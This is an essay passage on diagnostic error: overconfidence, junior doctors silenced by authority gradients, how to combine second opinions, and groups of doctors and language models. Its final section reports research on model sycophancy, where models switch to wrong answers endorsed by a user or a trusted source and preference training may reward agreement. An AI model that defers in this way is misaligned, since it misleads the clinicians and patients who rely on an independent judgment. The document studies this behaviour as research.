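Doctors have to treat patients before they know everything. *Bold and Wrong* acknowledges that a confident doctor reassures worried patients and gives their care direction. Underconfidence also does harm, and Aiyer and colleagues link it to delayed treatment and unnecessary tests.

But doctors can act decisively without feeling certain. The woman's doctor can treat her for heart failure at once, speak to her calmly, and still write "clot not excluded" in the notes.

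### Asking for help on the wrong cases

If doctors decide when to consult a second reader, their ability to tell their wrong diagnoses from their right ones (their resolution) limits how many errors that reader can catch. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* gives a rough idea of that limit. Residents wanted to consult at least one extra resource in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that could be due to chance.

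If those figures are accurate and help always exposes a mistake, residents who asked for help whenever they wanted it would catch 68% of their errors. They wanted help in 63% of all cases, and asking in a random 63% of cases would catch about 63% of the errors. Their own judgment about when to ask would therefore raise the share of errors caught by about five percentage points.

These were requests on a questionnaire, and a busy doctor would presumably ask for help much less often. In other studies, doctors' requests depended more on how unsure they were. Aiyer and colleagues report that American hospital doctors with lower confidence ordered more tests, and that better-calibrated pathologists were more likely to request tests when unsure. But in another study, greater confidence was associated with more referrals to specialists, so a request for help isn't always a sign of doubt.

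Friedman and colleagues concluded in 2005 that decision support "cannot rely exclusively on clinicians' perceptions of their needs". A second reader consulted only when a doctor feels unsure will miss many of the patients who need it most, so it would also have to review some cases in which the doctor sees no problem.

### A wrong diagnosis without a "maybe"

Overconfidence is also a problem when the doctor does consult a second reader. If doctors are as sure when they are wrong as when they are right, the reader can learn almost nothing from how confidently they word a diagnosis. If they hedged mainly when they were wrong, the reader could treat "possibly heart failure" as a reason to look harder and a flat "acute heart failure" as some evidence that the doctor had checked.

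Suppose the reader has the clues in the woman's case and puts the chance of a clot at 40%. Suppose it also assumes that doctors leave out any expression of doubt for 80% of their correct diagnoses but only 40% of their wrong ones. A flat statement then doubles the odds of heart failure:

9 : 6 in favour of heart failure, times 2, gives 18 : 6, which leaves a 25% chance of a clot.

If doctors in fact leave out the doubt for 70% of their wrong diagnoses, the odds of heart failure should rise by a factor of only about 1.14, and the chance of a clot is still 37%. These percentages are made up, and the calculation ignores any evidence from the doctor's choice of heart failure. But a reader that trusts a confident tone too much will dismiss a reasonable suspicion.

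The written diagnosis may also sound surer than the doctor feels, because a hurried doctor may not bother to type "probably" into a prompt. Aiyer and colleagues suggest that clinicians may adjust how certain they sound, because coworkers listen more to people who speak confidently.

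## Why do colleagues who notice an error stay silent?

A confident tone influences people even more when the speaker is their boss. Suppose a resident has noticed the 74-year-old woman's swollen calf, knows about her week in bed and her clear X-ray, and puts the chance of a clot at 40%. On the morning round, the consultant, the senior doctor in charge, says the patient has heart failure. The resident writes "acute heart failure" in the notes without mentioning a possible clot.

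Perhaps the consultant persuaded the resident. Consultants usually know more than residents, so their opinions should count for something. If this one triples the odds of heart failure, the sum is:

6 : 4 in favour of heart failure, times 3, gives 18 : 4, which leaves an 18% chance of a clot.

Or the resident may still believe 40% and have decided to keep quiet. The notes look the same either way, but a colleague who took the resident aside and asked would get different answers. Only the silent resident is hiding a better judgment than the one in the notes, because the persuaded resident no longer holds it. (Whether a language model that agrees with a doctor is holding back a better answer in the same way is a separate question.)

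Being persuaded can be reasonable, but tripling the odds makes sense only if the consultant has also looked at the woman's legs. Even then, an 18% chance of a clot is a good reason to scan her, so the persuaded resident ought to say something too.

### Authority gradients

An authority gradient is a difference in rank that makes it hard for a junior to challenge a senior. *The anatomy of clinical decision-making in multidisciplinary cancer meetings* traces the idea to aviation, where differences in seniority hindered communication between pilots and co-pilots. According to Moneypenny's *Axing the totem pole* (2013), Cosby and Croskerry defined it for medicine in 2004 as a significant difference in experience, perceived expertise or authority. Its effect depends on how large the difference seems to the people involved, and seniors often misjudge this. In an American survey that Moneypenny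 cites, every senior surgeon thought juniors could question their decisions, but only 55% of the juniors agreed.

Moneypenny describes a child who came to an emergency department with chickenpox. One of the doctors feared a life-threatening complication and told a senior colleague, who said to send the child home. The child died that night of a bacterial infection spreading through the deeper tissues. The chickenpox diagnosis was correct but incomplete, and the senior doctor looked no further.

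A medical student tells a similar story in *Final-year medical students' reflections on types of significant events in primary care*. The student suspected tuberculosis in a patient who had night sweats and a persistent cough, sometimes with blood, and who had been in contact with someone with similar symptoms. The doctor put the cough down to lung disease from working in the mines and prescribed prednisone, a steroid that can make tuberculosis worse. We have only the student's account, which doesn't give the final diagnosis.

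The doctor who worried about the child did speak up. So did the juniors in two of Moneypenny's other cases. A medical student told two surgeons that they were operating on the wrong kidney, and a junior doctor objected to injecting the cancer drug vincristine into the fluid around a patient's spinal cord. Both of these patients died. Moneypenny blames subordinates who won't speak up or who give in too readily, but in these cases the subordinates did raise the concern at first, a senior dismissed or ignored it, and the mistake went ahead.

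The vincristine case also shows how hard it is to tell afterwards whether a colleague was persuaded or just stayed silent. In Moneypenny's version, the junior gave the injection against his better judgment. Frame (2018) adds in *Finding your voice* that he questioned his senior repeatedly and eventually accepted the reassurances, which sounds more like persuasion.

### Giving the order in a simulator

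For *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis*, Sydor, Bould and Naik (2013) recruited 49 anaesthesia residents at two Canadian universities for a simulated operation. The patient was a Jehovah's Witness who had refused blood transfusions. During a crisis, an actor playing a new consultant told the resident to give blood. Most residents gave it, although they knew about the refusal.

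The researchers randomly assigned each resident to a team of actors who behaved either hierarchically or more like equals, then scored how strongly the resident challenged the order. The median score did not differ between the two kinds of team. Seniority made more difference. Final-year residents tended to challenge the consultant effectively, while second-year residents typically asked an isolated question or stated a concern without pursuing it.

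Some of the residents who gave the blood may have had no objection to hide, because they thought that saving the patient's life was right. Dolenska (2013), in *Consent in Jehovah's Witnesses*, pointed out that under British law the consultant's decision could have been legal and ethical unless the notes contained a valid written refusal. In a second letter, another anaesthetist, Nethercott, said the ethics were less clear than the researchers claimed.

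Interviews after the simulation suggest that others did disagree. One resident described phrasing an objection as a question so that the consultant wouldn't feel challenged. Another had connected the bag of blood to the patient's drip but felt he hadn't really "given blood", because someone else had made the decision.

Barzallo Salazar, Minkoff and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up*, used a mistake that was easier to recognise. They taught 55 medical students on a surgical simulator to burn tissue before cutting it. Each student then assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated operation. The surgeon made remarks such as "Your opinion is important" to a randomly chosen half of the students, and remarks such as "Do what I say. Save questions for next time" to the others. Later he told every student to cut without burning.

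Of the 28 encouraged students, 23 (82%) questioned the instruction and didn't cut. Of the 27 discouraged students, eight (30%) did.

All the students had just learned the correct order, and they couldn't tell from the surgeon's manner whether it applied here. The gap between the two groups therefore probably comes mostly from students who noticed the mistake but kept quiet. About 18% of the encouraged students went along with the mistake, perhaps because they trusted the surgeon or didn't notice. If the same was true of 18% of the discouraged students, then another 52% of them, about three quarters of those who said nothing or obeyed, would have objected to a friendlier surgeon. This estimate is rough, since a brusque surgeon may also seem more expert, and this one came close to forbidding questions.

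### The reasons people give

Colleagues who stay silent because they doubt their own knowledge are the most likely to be persuaded that the error is correct. In interviews for *Understanding determinants of infection control practices in surgery*, surgical trainees tended to assume that the consultant knew more than they did. Staff from other professions were more worried about offending the surgeon. One of them said, "I know it's not right, but I just prefer to not say anything".

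A senior's actions alone can persuade a junior that nothing is wrong. *Low on the Totem Pole* (Wachter, 2005) discusses a medical student who saw a surgical team insert a child's urinary catheter without the usual sterile preparation. The student was new to children's surgery, assumed the rules were different there, and dismissed the matter. The child later developed a urinary infection.

That student also learned why people fear speaking up. When he mentioned the catheter on a ward round, one senior doctor told him he shouldn't have raised it where the family might overhear, another said he should have raised it at the time, and neither thanked him. Seniors can also affect a junior's career, as Frame notes, so annoying one may harm the junior long after the conversation.

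Courtesy can weaken an objection without suppressing it. *Young surgeons on speaking up* (2016) reports interviews with 18 surgical residents, most of whom voiced concerns as questions. A question such as "Should we check her legs?" spares the consultant some embarrassment, but a busy consultant can answer "no" without learning that the resident has already checked them and found one calf swollen.

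People also keep quiet because they expect to be ignored. *'If You Don't Speak Up, It Will Eat You Up'* (Guraya, Ennab and colleagues, 2026) lists futility among the things clinicians consider before speaking up, along with damage to their reputation and relationships. The doctor who worried about the child with chickenpox would have good reason to expect to be ignored next time. Seniors are also usually right, so a junior who says nothing will usually see no harm result.

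Still, colleagues often do speak up. *Speaking Up About Patient Safety, Withholding Voice and Safety Climate* covers 771 trainees with clinical experience in Colombia, Mexico and Spain. More than a third had kept quiet in a risky situation, but 69% said they had stopped a colleague from making an error in the previous month. Willingness to speak up also depends on the type of problem. *Conflict in intensive care units*, a 2026 review, cites research in which 71% of trainees would raise a safety threat with a senior doctor but only 20% would raise unprofessional behaviour. A wrong diagnosis is a safety threat, but pointing it out also questions the senior doctor's competence, so it may be harder to mention than a missed safety check.

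These reasons are self-reported, and people don't always know why they stayed silent. In a simulation study quoted in The Human Diver's *Authority gradient*, 37% of participants had no answer when asked why they hadn't challenged a senior doctor, and only 12% mentioned the doctor's authority. In 35% of situations, though, they noticed that the plan conflicted with what they knew but decided not to mention it.

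### Teaching juniors to object

Graded assertiveness gives a junior increasingly direct ways to raise a concern. In one version Moneypenny describes, the junior asks a question, explains the concern, openly disagrees and finally acts to stop the mistake. The resident could ask whether the consultant has seen the woman's calf, then say that the calf and the clear X-ray suggest a clot. If that failed, the resident could say that the woman needs a scan before anyone settles on heart failure, and then call another senior doctor. The method is meant for when a senior has dismissed a concern once and the junior is about to give up.

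A colleague who has a script for speaking up still needs a specific concern to raise. In Chan's *The Case of the Justified Junior*, a teaching case for emergency doctors, a senior resident has anchored on the idea that an elderly woman who visits often has nothing much wrong with her. The student disagrees but can't say what the problem might be. Heather Murray, one of the experts commenting on the case, recommends graded wording but also tells the student to think through possible diagnoses, such as depression or delirium. That seems right, because "I'm worried" is much easier to dismiss than "I'm worried that she has a clot, because one calf is swollen".

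Whether such training works depends partly on what researchers measure. Clinicians readily say they would speak up. Schwappach and Gehring (2014), in *Silence That Can Be Dangerous*, gave 1,013 cancer doctors and nurses written scenarios. Depending on the details, 74% to 96% said they would speak up to a supervisor who failed to check a prescription. Most of Sydor's residents, who faced an actual person, gave the blood. The situations are too different to compare directly, but clinicians risk nothing by answering "I would object" on a questionnaire.

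The same problem affects studies of training. The literature review *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals* includes three studies in which more participants felt able to speak up after training, but only two in which interns' or residents' behaviour improved.

Trials that measured behaviour had mixed results on whether training helps clinicians speak up. *Challenging authority during an emergency* (Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie, 2017) found that anaesthesia residents did better in a simulated emergency after specific training in challenging a supervisor than after general teamwork training. But *Improving anesthesiologists' ability to speak up in the operating room* (Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart, 2015) found no improvement in how practising anaesthetists randomised to a workshop spoke up in a simulation.

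*A multi institution longitudinal randomised control trial of speaking up* tested whether extra practice would help respiratory therapy students at two Canadian colleges. All the students had classroom teaching on how to voice a concern. Half, chosen at random, also practised on a computer simulation in which they had to convince a doctor to change a patient's treatment. The researchers then tested the students in person with actors playing doctors who made mistakes. Students counted as speaking up only if they challenged the doctor three times.

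| Students who spoke up | With extra practice | Without |
|---|---|---|
| First test, about two weeks later | 18 of 23 (78%) | 19 of 27 (70%) |
| Second test, about six months later | 9 of 16 (56%) | 10 of 18 (56%) |

The extra practice made no significant difference in either test, but the trial was small and could have missed a modest effect. In the second test, only three of the 34 students used any of the standard phrases they had learned.

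In the second test, the doctor broke sterile procedure in increasingly obvious ways, at one point retrieving a line from a rubbish bin and carrying on with it. To the researchers' surprise, some students who had said nothing seemed to look straight at this but couldn't recall it afterwards. Almost all of them understood why it was wrong once someone told them. They had stayed silent because their attention was on the ventilator, not because they were persuaded or afraid, so assertiveness training wouldn't have helped them speak up.

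In the first test, 95% of students at one college spoke up, compared with 60% at the other. The researchers asked around and learned that an instructor at the more outspoken college had practised challenging authority with students since the start of the course. Years of such practice may well work better than a single workshop, but the researchers didn't randomly assign students to the colleges, so the instructor may not explain the difference.

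Reviews give little reason for optimism about short courses. Jones (2021) reviewed 34 studies of attempts to get healthcare workers to speak up, and most were inconclusive. Guraya and colleagues, drawing on several reviews, describe the gains as modest, uneven and hard to sustain.

### Asking seniors to invite it

A few remarks from the surgeon produced the 52-point gap in Barzallo Salazar's experiment, which is much larger than any in the training trials. This makes changing how seniors behave look more promising than training juniors. But the less hierarchical team in Sydor's experiment made no measurable difference. Burtscher (2020) also found no significant effect of hierarchy or leadership on how often nurses spoke up in 39 teams during simulated emergencies.

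One possible explanation is that the surgeon in Barzallo Salazar's study told students explicitly whether he wanted their opinion, whereas a generally friendly team leaves juniors to guess whether theirs is welcome. The students also knew exactly what the mistake was. An invitation can help someone voice an objection they already have, but it won't do much for a junior who is unsure what is wrong.

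*Conflict in intensive care units* reports that the strongest predictor of how safe staff feel on ward rounds is how inclusive senior doctors are, though feeling safe is different from speaking up. Senior doctors may also invite staff to speak up without wanting them to. Wachter cites a survey in which nearly half of surgeons said they would not want coworkers to raise safety concerns during an operation, while almost every airline pilot wanted to be questioned.

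Surgeons have a point when a patient is bleeding and someone has to give orders, and Frame accepts that a steep authority gradient can help in a crisis. But the consultant deciding between heart failure and a clot on a ward round has time to ask the resident, "What would make you think this isn't heart failure?" and to thank them for the answer even if it's wrong.

### When nobody objects

*Speaking up* (Srivastava, 2013) describes two physicians who each doubted whether a patient was fit for surgery but did not say so. After the patient died, they discovered that they had shared this doubt. Anyone relying on them to catch the problem would have thought that neither had concerns.

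This is how a human check can fail even when the checker has noticed the error. The resident's entry in the woman's notes looks like a second doctor's agreement, which may make the consultant more confident. The resident would face the consultant's annoyance after a false alarm, while the woman would suffer from a missed clot. Having heard no objection, the consultant has no obvious reason to go back and look at her legs.

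## When does a second opinion make a diagnosis more accurate?

After the ward round, the 74-year-old woman's notes contain two entries for heart failure, the consultant's and the resident's. The second entry should make people more confident in the diagnosis only if the resident might have written something else had the consultant been wrong. A resident who has decided to keep quiet would have written heart failure either way, so the entry doesn't help check the consultant's diagnosis.

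### What agreement is worth

Let p be the probability that the first doctor's diagnosis is right. Let a be the probability that a second reader agrees with a right diagnosis, and b the probability that they agree with a wrong one. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the diagnosis is right once the reader has agreed with it:

P(right given agreement) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The top of the fraction is the share of all cases in which the doctor is right and the reader agrees. The bottom is that share plus the share of all cases in which the doctor is wrong and the reader agrees.

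In a hypothetical case, a doctor is right 75% of the time, and a reader agrees with 80% of the doctor's right diagnoses and 5% of the wrong ones.

(0.75 × 0.80) / (0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.05) = 0.60 / 0.6125 = 0.98

The reader disputes 95% of the doctor's errors and 20% of the doctor's correct diagnoses. When the reader agrees, the chance that the diagnosis is right rises from 75% to 98%. In 100 patients, the reader makes about 24 justified objections and 15 mistaken ones, so an objection is a good reason to look at the patient again, but not enough to adopt the reader's answer without checking it.

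The reader can achieve this without exceptional skill. Suppose the reader works alone and is right 80% of the time. If there are several possible wrong diagnoses, and the reader chooses the same one as the first doctor in a quarter of the cases they both get wrong, b is 0.20 × 0.25, or 0.05. If only two diagnoses were possible, they would always agree when both were wrong. Then b would be 0.20, and agreement would raise the chance of being right only to 92%.

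All this assumes the judgments are independent, meaning that neither doctor has influenced the other and they don't share the same blind spots. The table shows what happens when they aren't, again with made-up numbers and a first doctor who is right 75% of the time.

| Second reader | a | b | Chance the diagnosis is right after agreement | Errors the reader disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.80 | 0.05 | 98% | 95% |
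| Shares a blind spot with the first doctor | 0.80 | 0.40 | 86% | 60% |
| Writes down whatever the first doctor says | 1 | 1 | 75% | 0% |

The reader in the second row might be a colleague who also never learned that a clot can raise BNP. This colleague agrees with right diagnoses as often as the independent reader does, so the problem wouldn't show up in cases the doctor diagnosed correctly. The silent resident belongs in the third row. A model that has seen the doctor's answer may also move towards it, agreeing more often with both right and wrong diagnoses.

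Two readers can also make the same error because they were given the same bad information. If the first doctor's note misdescribes the woman's legs, everyone who relies on it starts from that mistake, even if they reason independently.

### Adding up separate opinions

The simplest way to combine three opinions is a majority vote. Suppose three doctors are choosing between heart failure and a clot, each is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right in 42% of cases and exactly two are right in another 42%, so the majority is right 84% of the time. If the three always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 75% of the time, the same as one doctor alone.

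Real readers fall somewhere in between. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, participants working without AI were right 67.8% of the time, and majority votes among them were right 70.5% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the votes would have been right 75.6% of the time, so shared errors removed about two thirds of the possible gain. Participants who had AI help during the task made errors that were less alike, perhaps because the AI corrected mistakes that many of them had in common. A shared adviser therefore doesn't always make people's errors more alike.

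A vote can also be less accurate than the best person voting. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses* describes a 2016 study in which Ralf Kurvers and colleagues examined more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by more than 140 doctors. They combined the doctors' separate diagnoses by taking either the majority's answer or the most confident doctor's. The combined answer was more accurate than the best doctor's only when the doctors in the group were about equally accurate.

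A majority vote can be less accurate than the best doctor alone. If one doctor is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 65% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 83% of the time. The two weaker doctors overrule the stronger one's correct diagnoses more often than they correct the wrong ones.

Hospitals usually don't know who their best diagnostician is, so they can't simply ask that person. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, a 2018 study of spine images, found the same condition for pooling as Kurvers did. It still favours pooling when nobody knows how good each reader is, because the group is more accurate than the average reader.

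A doctor's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Blanchard and colleagues (2024), in *Collective intelligence increases diagnostic accuracy in a general practice setting*, pooled the diagnoses of 260 family doctors who had read written cases and 30 who had seen actors playing patients. Counting every doctor's vote equally improved accuracy much more than using the most confident doctor's diagnosis.

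### Merging lists of diagnoses

Diagnosing cancer from an image is mostly a yes-or-no question, whereas a breathless patient could have any of dozens of conditions. To handle this range, Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) merged physicians' ranked lists of diagnoses in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*. A diagnosis scored 1 point for each physician who ranked it first, 1/2 for each who ranked it second and 1/3 for each who ranked it third.

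Suppose the woman's doctor lists heart failure, pneumonia and a clot, in that order, and a colleague who hasn't seen this list puts a clot first and heart failure second. Heart failure scores 1.5, a clot 1.33 and pneumonia 0.5. The clot moves from last place to a close second, and a third doctor who put it first would move it to the top.

Barnett and colleagues applied the method to 1,572 teaching cases on the Human Diagnosis Project, a website where doctors and medical students practise diagnosis. The 2,069 users worked separately, and the researchers grouped them only in the analysis. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the top three. Individuals were correct in 62.5% of cases, pairs in about 75%, groups of five in about 80% and groups of nine in 85.6%, so more than half of the total gain came from the second opinion.

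Pairs of doctors from outside a specialty were also right more often on cases in that specialty than individual specialists were (77.7% compared with 66.3%).

Some of the gain for pairs may come from having more guesses, since a merged list can hold three diagnoses, while someone who enters a single diagnosis has one chance to be right. But when Barnett and colleagues allowed only one diagnosis per person and one per group, groups of nine still beat individuals by 19.7 percentage points, so extra guesses can't explain the gain for large groups.

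One of the researchers had to score the users' answers by hand, which would be impractical in a hospital. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* replaced this step with software that matches diagnoses to standard medical terms. According to *Collective intelligence can help reduce medical misdiagnoses*, single diagnosticians were right on 46% of 1,333 cases from the same website, and groups of ten were right on 76%.

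These are large effects, but every user received the same case, with the important findings already collected and organised. Pooling could therefore help with anchoring but would do less to prevent premature closure. If the first doctor never examined the woman's legs, nine colleagues reading the notes wouldn't know about her calf either, although one of them might ask about it.

### Should the doctors talk to each other?

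Doctors who discuss a case can correct each other and share what they know, although independence seems to imply that they should keep their opinions to themselves until someone counts them.

*Diagnostic Performance by Medical Students Working Individually or in Teams* (Hautz, Kämmer and colleagues, 2015) compared 28 fourth-year students in Berlin who worked alone with 60 who worked in pairs. They diagnosed six simulated patients in respiratory distress. For each patient, they chose tests from a list of 30 and then a diagnosis from a list of 20. The pairs were right in 67.8% of cases and the individuals in 50.0%.

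To check whether the pairs did better only because they were more likely to include a good student, the researchers also formed imaginary pairs from students who had worked alone, and took the more confident student's answer. These answers were right 56.7% of the time, well below the rate for real pairs. So the conversation seems to have helped, though choosing the more confident answer is a weak way to combine opinions and may have made the real pairs look better by comparison.

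Conversation also made the students more confident, but no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Pairs rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for individuals. The two members of a pair did differ more in confidence when their joint answer was wrong, so a consultant who notices that the resident sounds less sure might take that as a reason to ask why.

*Crowdsourcing a diagnosis?* found that groups did better than individuals, whether the members discussed the case or the researchers combined their separate answers. It found no difference between the two approaches, but according to the paper, this may be due to how the answers were combined. Groups of six did no better than groups of three.

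Whether discussion helps probably depends a lot on who is talking and what they know. The Berlin students were equals, started each case together before anyone had proposed a diagnosis, and shared all the information. The review *Collective intelligence in medical decision-making* reports that groups of doctors diagnosed more accurately when they had complete information than when some of it was hidden or missing. The resident who keeps quiet about the swollen calf leaves the consultant with incomplete information.

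#### When opinions converge

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, found that just seeing other people's answers can make a group's judgment worse. They asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, to estimate quantities such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy or the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. The students answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds they saw nothing, the group's average, or everyone's estimates.

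When students saw other people's answers, their own answers became more similar and their confidence rose, but the group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate. An outsider who saw 12 similar answers would have trusted them more without good reason.

Lorenz and colleagues explain the role of disagreement with a result known as the diversity prediction theorem:

error of the group's average = average error of its members − diversity

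An error here is the squared distance of an estimate from the truth, and diversity is the average squared distance of the members' estimates from the group's average. Suppose the true chance of a clot, given the woman's clues, is 40%, and two doctors separately estimate 20% and 50%. Their average, 35%, is close to the truth because one guessed low and the other high.

| Estimates | Average error of the two doctors | Diversity | Error of their average |
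|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 50% | 250 | 225 | 25 |
| Both settle on 35% | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Both settle on 20% | 400 | 0 | 400 |

Their average is no better than before if they meet in the middle, and far worse if the doctor who said 50% gives in to the one who said 20%. Lorenz's students answered anonymously in separate cubicles, so none of them was under pressure to defer to a superior. A steep authority gradient could make the last row more likely.

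*Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2023) reports a more encouraging result from 2,941 clinicians. Each clinician read a written case, estimated the patient's risk of harm and recommended a treatment, then had two chances to revise both answers. Some worked alone, while others belonged to anonymous networks of 40 in which each person saw the average risk estimate of four others. Everyone in a network had the same number of connections, so nobody could dominate the group.

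On a scale from 0 to 100, accuracy rose by 5.0 points in the networks and 2.5 points among clinicians working alone. The clinicians who started out least accurate improved most, from 46.1 to 62.9 in the networks and from 47.2 to 55.9 alone. The most accurate quarter fell by about three points in both groups, so sharing estimates didn't noticeably reduce their accuracy. Less accurate clinicians changed their estimates more, which gave the accurate ones more influence without anyone having to identify them.

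This result is compatible with Lorenz's because Lorenz looked mainly at the group's combined answer, while Centola looked at each clinician's own. In the second row of the table, the doctors' average stays the same but each doctor's estimate improves. The theorem implies that individual estimates also improved on average in Zurich, because diversity fell sharply while the error of the combined answer hardly changed.

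One doctor on the ward makes the decisions about the woman's care, so an exchange that improves that doctor's own estimate is worth having. But afterwards, nobody should count the two doctors' matching estimates as two independent opinions.

Sharing estimates doesn't always help, either. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of sharing depends on the combination of how much a few people dominate the exchange and how the first estimates are distributed. Centola and colleagues note that real medical networks often centre on senior doctors and prominent specialists, which can amplify one person's mistake. Their result supports letting doctors compare anonymous estimates, but it gives little reason to rely on the usual ward round.

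### Groups of doctors and models

If the best second reader makes different mistakes from the first, a language model might be a better choice than another doctor. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, tested this with 2,133 written cases and 40,762 sets of diagnoses by doctors, again from the Human Diagnosis Project. They gave the same cases to Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0, Llama 2 70B and Mistral Large. Each of the five models listed its five most probable diagnoses without seeing any doctor's answer.

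The researchers merged the lists much as Barnett had, but gave more weight to sources that had been more accurate on a separate set of cases. One doctor combined with one model did better than either alone. Adding one of the two best models to a group of doctors helped more than adding another doctor. Even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average doctor, generally helped a little.

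Four of the five models beat the average doctor, but adding a doctor still improved them because doctors often had the right answer when the model didn't. The ranges below cover the five models.

| Who left out the right diagnosis | How often | Who might supply it | How often they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 34–54% of cases | One doctor | 30–38% of those cases |
| One doctor | 49% | Model | 31–51% |
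| Model | 34–54% | Five doctors pooled | 55–65% |
| Five doctors pooled | 22% | Model | 17–32% |

When doctors gave a diagnosis that the model had missed, they usually ranked it first, so it scored a full point in the merged list.

When readers make different errors, their wrong answers are also less likely to match. Zöller and colleagues used a terminology with more than 83,000 disorders, so two readers who go wrong for different reasons will seldom choose the same wrong one. The right diagnosis therefore gets points from everyone who finds it, while the remaining points are divided among the wrong ones. In the formula for agreement, this means that b is low.

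The models were much less independent of each other. They agreed on their first diagnosis more often with one another than with doctors, and the difference was especially large when both answers were wrong, probably because the models were trained on much of the same text. If a doctor asks three chatbots about the woman and all three answer "heart failure", the doctor therefore has less evidence than three independent opinions would provide, even if the doctor never mentioned a suspected diagnosis. Still, all five models combined generally matched or beat the best single one.

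These results can be reconciled with Kurvers's finding that a group beats its best member only if the members are similarly accurate. Kurvers used a majority vote that counted every doctor equally, while Zöller and colleagues gave more accurate sources more weight. With this weighting, a weaker reader can help on cases where the stronger one has no good answer, without outvoting it on other cases.

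Zöller and colleagues expect smaller gains in practice, because the website's editors may have chosen cases for their educational interest and left out many routine ones. All five models are also far behind those available in late 2026. Adding a doctor helped the best model least, so a doctor may contribute less to a stronger model. But the study can't establish this, because the stronger model's remaining errors may be ones that doctors seldom make.

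It also doesn't describe how most doctors use a chatbot. They usually read the model's answer and then decide, whereas here the doctor and the model answered separately and a formula combined their lists. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared these two arrangements using ten existing datasets. Four were medical, covering skin cancer and colonoscopy, and the rest included fake videos and misleading news headlines. In the first arrangement, a person saw the AI's advice before making a final decision. In the second, a person and the AI judged separately, and a second person broke the tie if they disagreed. The researchers simulated the second arrangement from answers people had given without AI.

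The second arrangement was more accurate in all ten sets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. People who disagreed with correct AI advice adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas the tiebreaker sided with a correct AI 71% of the time. The drawback is that this arrangement requires a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

Keeping the judgments separate did not make their errors fully independent. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the tiebreaker gave a different answer from the AI only 47% of the time, even though no tiebreaker had seen the AI's answer. Some cases seem to mislead both people and machines. If the first person and the AI made the same mistake, they agreed, so no tiebreaker was called. When the AI was wrong, this arrangement was about 12 points less accurate than giving people the AI's advice. It was more accurate overall because the AI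 was right 77% of the time.

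## When a language model agrees with a suggested diagnosis, is it anchored or deferring?

Once a doctor's diagnosis is in the prompt, a model's answer is no longer an independent judgment. Suppose the 74-year-old woman's doctor types in her findings and adds "probably acute heart failure", and the model replies that acute heart failure is the most likely diagnosis.

A model that agrees with a suggested diagnosis might have given the same answer without the suggestion. If a user believes that 18 − 12 is 6 and the model answers 6, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) classifies this as genuine agreement because the claim is true. To find out whether a suggestion affects the answer, researchers ask the same question with and without it and count how often the answer changes.

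When the answer does change, there are at least three possible explanations. The model may be anchored, so that a diagnosis pulls its answer closer just by appearing in the prompt, as the number on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel pulled people's estimates. Or the model may be doing too much in-context updating, which is revising an answer in light of information in the prompt or conversation. A doctor's opinion is information, so some revision is reasonable, but the model may give the opinion too much weight. The third possibility is social deference, which is agreement that depends on who holds a view or who will judge the answer, not on the evidence.

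Small changes to the prompt can help tell these explanations apart.

| Change to the prompt | If the model is anchored | If it updates too much | If it defers socially |
|---|---|---|---|
| An acquaintance, not the doctor, suggests heart failure | Same agreement | Less, if the acquaintance seems less reliable | Much less |
| A cardiologist suggests heart failure and the doctor offers no view | Same agreement | More | Less |
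| The doctor will never see the answer | Same agreement | Same agreement | Less |

### How training could reward agreement

One possible cause of social deference is that companies train chatbots partly on human preferences. People compare answers and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the company adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) summarises earlier research in which both people and these scoring models rated answers higher when they affirmed the user's view. A rater who wrongly believes that a patient has heart failure may prefer an answer that agrees, in which case the training rewards a mistake.

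This could explain where the habit comes from, but it doesn't show what the model learned. The same rewards might teach a model to please the user, or to repeat whichever answer the prompt favours, which in a conversation is usually the user's.

### Who makes the claim?

Shapira and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic. Both companies have since released newer models. They used hard multiple-choice questions from many subjects and kept those the model answered correctly. Then they added a sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model judged most plausible.

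In one version, the user wrote "I believe the answer is" followed by the wrong option. In others, the user said that a friend or another person had chosen it. The remaining versions attributed the wrong option to a professor, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool that the model had called.

The models switched to wrong answers suggested by every kind of source, but far more often for credible sources than for the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt said it was right 90% of the time than when the prompt gave a lower figure. This pattern is consistent with updating on evidence and hard to explain as anchoring, because even a number from a wheel of fortune, which has no track record of accuracy, moves people's estimates.

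In a further test, the prompt said that the user favored one wrong option and another source, such as a professor, favored a different wrong one. When the models changed their answer, they chose the more trustworthy source's option more often than the user's, in many cases by a large margin. If sycophancy toward the user were the main cause of these changes, the models would have chosen the user's option more often.

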